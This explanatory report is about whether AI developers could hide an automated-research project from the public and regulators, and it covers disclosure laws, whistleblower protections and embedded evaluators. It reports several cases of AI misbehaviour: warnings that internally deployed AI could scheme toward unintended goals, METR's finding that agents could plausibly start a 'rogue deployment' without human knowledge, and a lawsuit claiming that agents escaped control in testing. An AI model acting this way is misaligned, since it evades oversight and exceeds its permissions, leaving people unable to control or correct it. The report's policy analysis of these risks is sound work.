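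OpenAI disclosed Astra's Critical rating for hacking and let only a small group of testers use the model's full cyber abilities. On 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. Mathematicians could check the results, many of which came with computer-verified proofs, but they couldn't use the model or find out what else it could do. OpenAI gained prestige from the manuscripts, and a developer that wanted to hide such a model would have to give that up.

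The known gaps between a developer's internal use of a model and its disclosure range from weeks to a few months. This sample is biased because outsiders can't count models that developers have kept secret.

A company can keep a model from the public for some time while a few officials and evaluators know about it. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Lau and Frame (2026), in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government's CAISI early access to unreleased models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024.

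### Whether automated research could restore secrecy

Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced AI systems to run first inside the companies that develop them. They warn that such a system could scheme, covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. They also warn that a company could use its best models to build better ones, gain an enormous lead within months, and tell nobody until afterward.

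A developer would have reasons to keep a project secret. It may gain more from using a model that can do research than from selling it. An announcement would make competitors try harder and give spies a target, and a frightened government might stop the project or take it over. A government that saw a military advantage might insist on secrecy.

Automation would also make secrets easier to keep. Yudkowsky doubted that 150 employees could keep an idea to themselves. If AI systems did most of the engineering, a few senior researchers could direct thousands of them, and the company would need to trust only those few people. It could record everything the AI systems wrote, question them for as long as it liked, and erase their memories afterwards. It could also move junior staff to other projects instead of dismissing them, to avoid a wave of departures that might alert outsiders.

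AI assistants could also help a company compartmentalize its research while losing less of the benefit of combining ideas from different teams. An assistant with access to secret documents might give a researcher the one answer they needed without showing them the documents.

It wouldn't have to stay silent for long, either. If the decisive period lasted only a few months, the silence would not be much longer than some of the gaps that already occur. Most of the data centres would already exist, and one running AI researchers looks just like one serving customers. An outsider might calculate that a company has far more chips than its customers could be using, but they would need to know how many people use its models and how much computing each answer takes.

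Cost is the most obvious reason to doubt that a whole project could stay hidden. Guesses at the price run from $70 million to $2 trillion, too wide a range to settle much, but a project in the upper half would need outside money. Investors care about users and revenue, and a company that holds back its best model loses both to rivals that release theirs. A new model takes the lead about every seven weeks, so the company's public products would soon look second-rate. It could keep selling weaker models, or sell limited access to a few rich clients such as trading firms. Either might bring in too little, although a government could make up the difference.

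Competition also makes secrecy harder, because if several companies are close together, one of them will probably release something similar to the secret project's system and reveal what is possible. The secret project therefore needs a large lead before its automated researchers have had time to build one. It may also need customers, if developers turn out to learn things from real use that they can't learn from tests.

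Many employees would also notice a hidden project, even if few of them worked on it. Chips are scarce inside every laboratory, and people whose experiments are waiting in a queue will ask what is using the chips. Secrecy gets easier as the company depends on fewer people, but that change would be hard to hide from the staff being replaced.

The events of 2026 give another reason for doubt, because AI workers haven't been easy to contain. The Hugging Face attack revealed an unreleased model that OpenAI hadn't meant to announce. METR concluded that agents inside the four companies in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though METR didn't think the agents could have made the deployment hard to shut down. A company that uses AI to keep a secret has to control the AI. Every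 laboratory is working on such control, so this obstacle to secrecy may not last.

A private company seems unlikely to keep a project secret from beginning to end. It seems much more plausible that outsiders would badly underestimate how fast a company is moving for a few months. Even a company willing to explain itself may not measure its own speed well. In its February risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the wording of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

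### What the law makes a company disclose

As of December 2026, most disclosure rules applied only when a developer released a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that these rules miss much of the danger from internal use, since a system that can change code, call on other AI systems and start training runs may create risks that no single check would catch.

| Rule | Status | What it requires for a model used only internally | Who finds out |
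|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports of critical incidents within 15 days, and summaries of the developer's own risk assessments | The state's emergency office |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, and quarterly summaries of risk assessments | A new state office, DIGIT |
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | Little, if the use is purely internal | The European Commission |
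| US federal review | Voluntary since June 2026 | Nothing until the developer prepares a release | Federal agencies |

New York's law comes closest to covering a hidden model. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that large developers must send the state a summary of such risks from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 will normally be due by 30 April. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for companies that spend billions on data centres.

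The public won't necessarily see those summaries. Developers have to publish their safety frameworks, and a report on each model when they deploy it, but they can redact some material. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), anyone may report a suspected incident to DIGIT, but this helps only if somebody outside the project has noticed one.

A project that wanted to hide could also stay below the legal thresholds. Both state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than that, so it wouldn't qualify. The duty to summarise internal risks applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, so a well-funded start-up with nothing on sale would be exempt however capable its model was. New York's definition of catastrophic risk also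 excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ training operations. But the Act regulates models that developers put on the European market, and exempts research and testing before that. One of its recitals excludes a model that a company develops and uses for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. Automated AI research might qualify for this exclusion, although a regulator could argue that research behind a product is essential to it. Stix and Pistillo examined more than 20 legal texts for wording that might already cover internal deployment, and concluded that such coverage depends on "specific interpretations".

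President Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking developers to submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the order as going further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry. But developers can decline, and the order doesn't cover a model that never leaves the company.

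Congress may go further. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require audits by licensed outside organisations. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was rewriting it in November to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. The bill was still a proposal at the start of December, with a new Congress due in January.

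Courts can reach further than these rules, but usually only after something has gone wrong. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still claims it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't been open about it (quoted in Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to investigate, and no court has ruled on the claims.

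### Employees who might speak up

An employee who wanted to expose a secret project would need evidence. Companies and commentators talk about AI speeding up research so often that a claim without evidence would not stand out. Logs, the model's output or internal messages would be far more convincing, but a confidentiality agreement normally forbids taking them.

Ordinary American whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that this did not protect the OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who wrote an open letter in 2024, because the dangers they feared weren't illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the demand after the press reported it.

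SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who merely notices that an undisclosed model is running most of the company's research may not be covered.

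The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the danger broke no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed it as pending in November.

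### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. These evaluators could see an unreleased model without waiting for a leak or an accident. At the end of the month both companies signed a White House accord promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have no uniform rules for dealing with the companies.

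Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays for the work and with which it already had a joint business group (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). It then gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessors have. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's findings (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). It can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

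OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, but METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and Transluce's initial work lasts six weeks. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

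The evaluators will also depend on what staff are willing to say. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In October it had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

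METR's pilot in early 2026 had weaknesses. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its assessment. It wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, which could refuse to take part next time.

More openness about unreleased models would help competitors too. Even if it left out the architecture, a public report on a secret model might spur them on, as GPT-3 did with Google and DeepMind. Confidential reports to a regulator, like New York's quarterly summaries, largely avoid this, but the public then has to trust that the regulator understands the reports and will act on them.
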